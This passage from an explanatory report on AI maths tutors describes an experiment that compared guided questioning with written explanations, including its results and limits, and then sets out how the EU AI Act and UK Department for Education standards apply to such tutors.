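One problem gave 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate. A participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked for the perimeter without a gate, got 2x + 2y, and asked what the gate would change. The participant explained that "we don't need that side", which showed that they had removed a whole side instead of ten feet. One more question led to 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The participant's replies made the error clear, so the tutor did not need to have it on a list or guess it from the first answer.

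Participants corrected 131 of their 206 errors (64 percent) in these conversations. On harder versions of the practice problems, they then scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than the average of the two groups that read explanations. They had no advantage on a related problem or on one that combined several skills. The 9-point difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the researchers had predicted no benefit. The evidence is stronger that participants found the session less frustrating and more interesting than those who read explanations did.

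The conversations took 13.3 minutes on average, compared with about 7 for explanations. The other groups could have spent the extra six minutes on more practice, so the experiment cannot show that the questions helped more than additional problems would have. Participants were also tested immediately afterwards, and nobody checked what they remembered later.

Personalised explanations were not measurably better than general ones. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. But the result fits the 1989 comparison of error-specific help with reteaching.

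Guided questions can still frustrate students, as they did when LearnLM kept asking them after a correct answer. In the fencing experiment, the tutor confirmed a correct equation, explained it briefly and let the participant continue, which may be one reason participants were less frustrated. They were also paid adults, who may be more patient than teenagers in a mathematics lesson.

### What the rules require

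The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, these include systems that schools use to evaluate what students have learned, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". Read literally, that could cover any tutor that uses its evaluations to choose a student's next task.

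The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* defines high-risk systems more narrowly, and treats a learning assistant as high-risk if teachers use its reports to help decide grades. A language-learning app that people use by choice is not high-risk, and neither is a tool that adapts lessons for students with dyslexia or autism but does not assess them. A tutor's legal status may therefore depend on how a school uses the tutor's reports. The Commission published draft guidelines on the classification in May 2026 and has until August 2027 to publish the final version.

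The European Commission's *Article 15* requires makers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. One way to achieve this is a backup plan, which in a tutor could mean passing a student to a teacher. If a system keeps learning in use, its maker must limit the risk that biased outputs will influence later ones, as in the 405 − 160 example.

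The article sets no minimum accuracy and does not specify which students' work a maker must test its tutor on. The maker of the brittle tutor described earlier could truthfully advertise its 95 percent score on a test with few surprises. The tutor might still violate the duty of resilience, but a regulator would need evidence from unfamiliar students to show this.

Monitoring could provide that evidence. Article 72, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, requires makers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on such plans, including a template.

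Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amendment adopted in June 2026 moved the requirements for high-risk systems in education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The requirements were delayed partly because the technical standards that would spell them out were late.

The UK has taken a lighter approach for schools in England. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025) sets out product safety standards as guidance for suppliers, and schools can use them when choosing software. The standards cover filtering, monitoring, reporting, design and testing. In January 2026 the department added standards on students' cognitive, emotional and social development. To find out how a tutor handles unfamiliar methods, a school can ask the supplier how accurate the tutor is on work from students who learned those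 methods, and when this was last tested.
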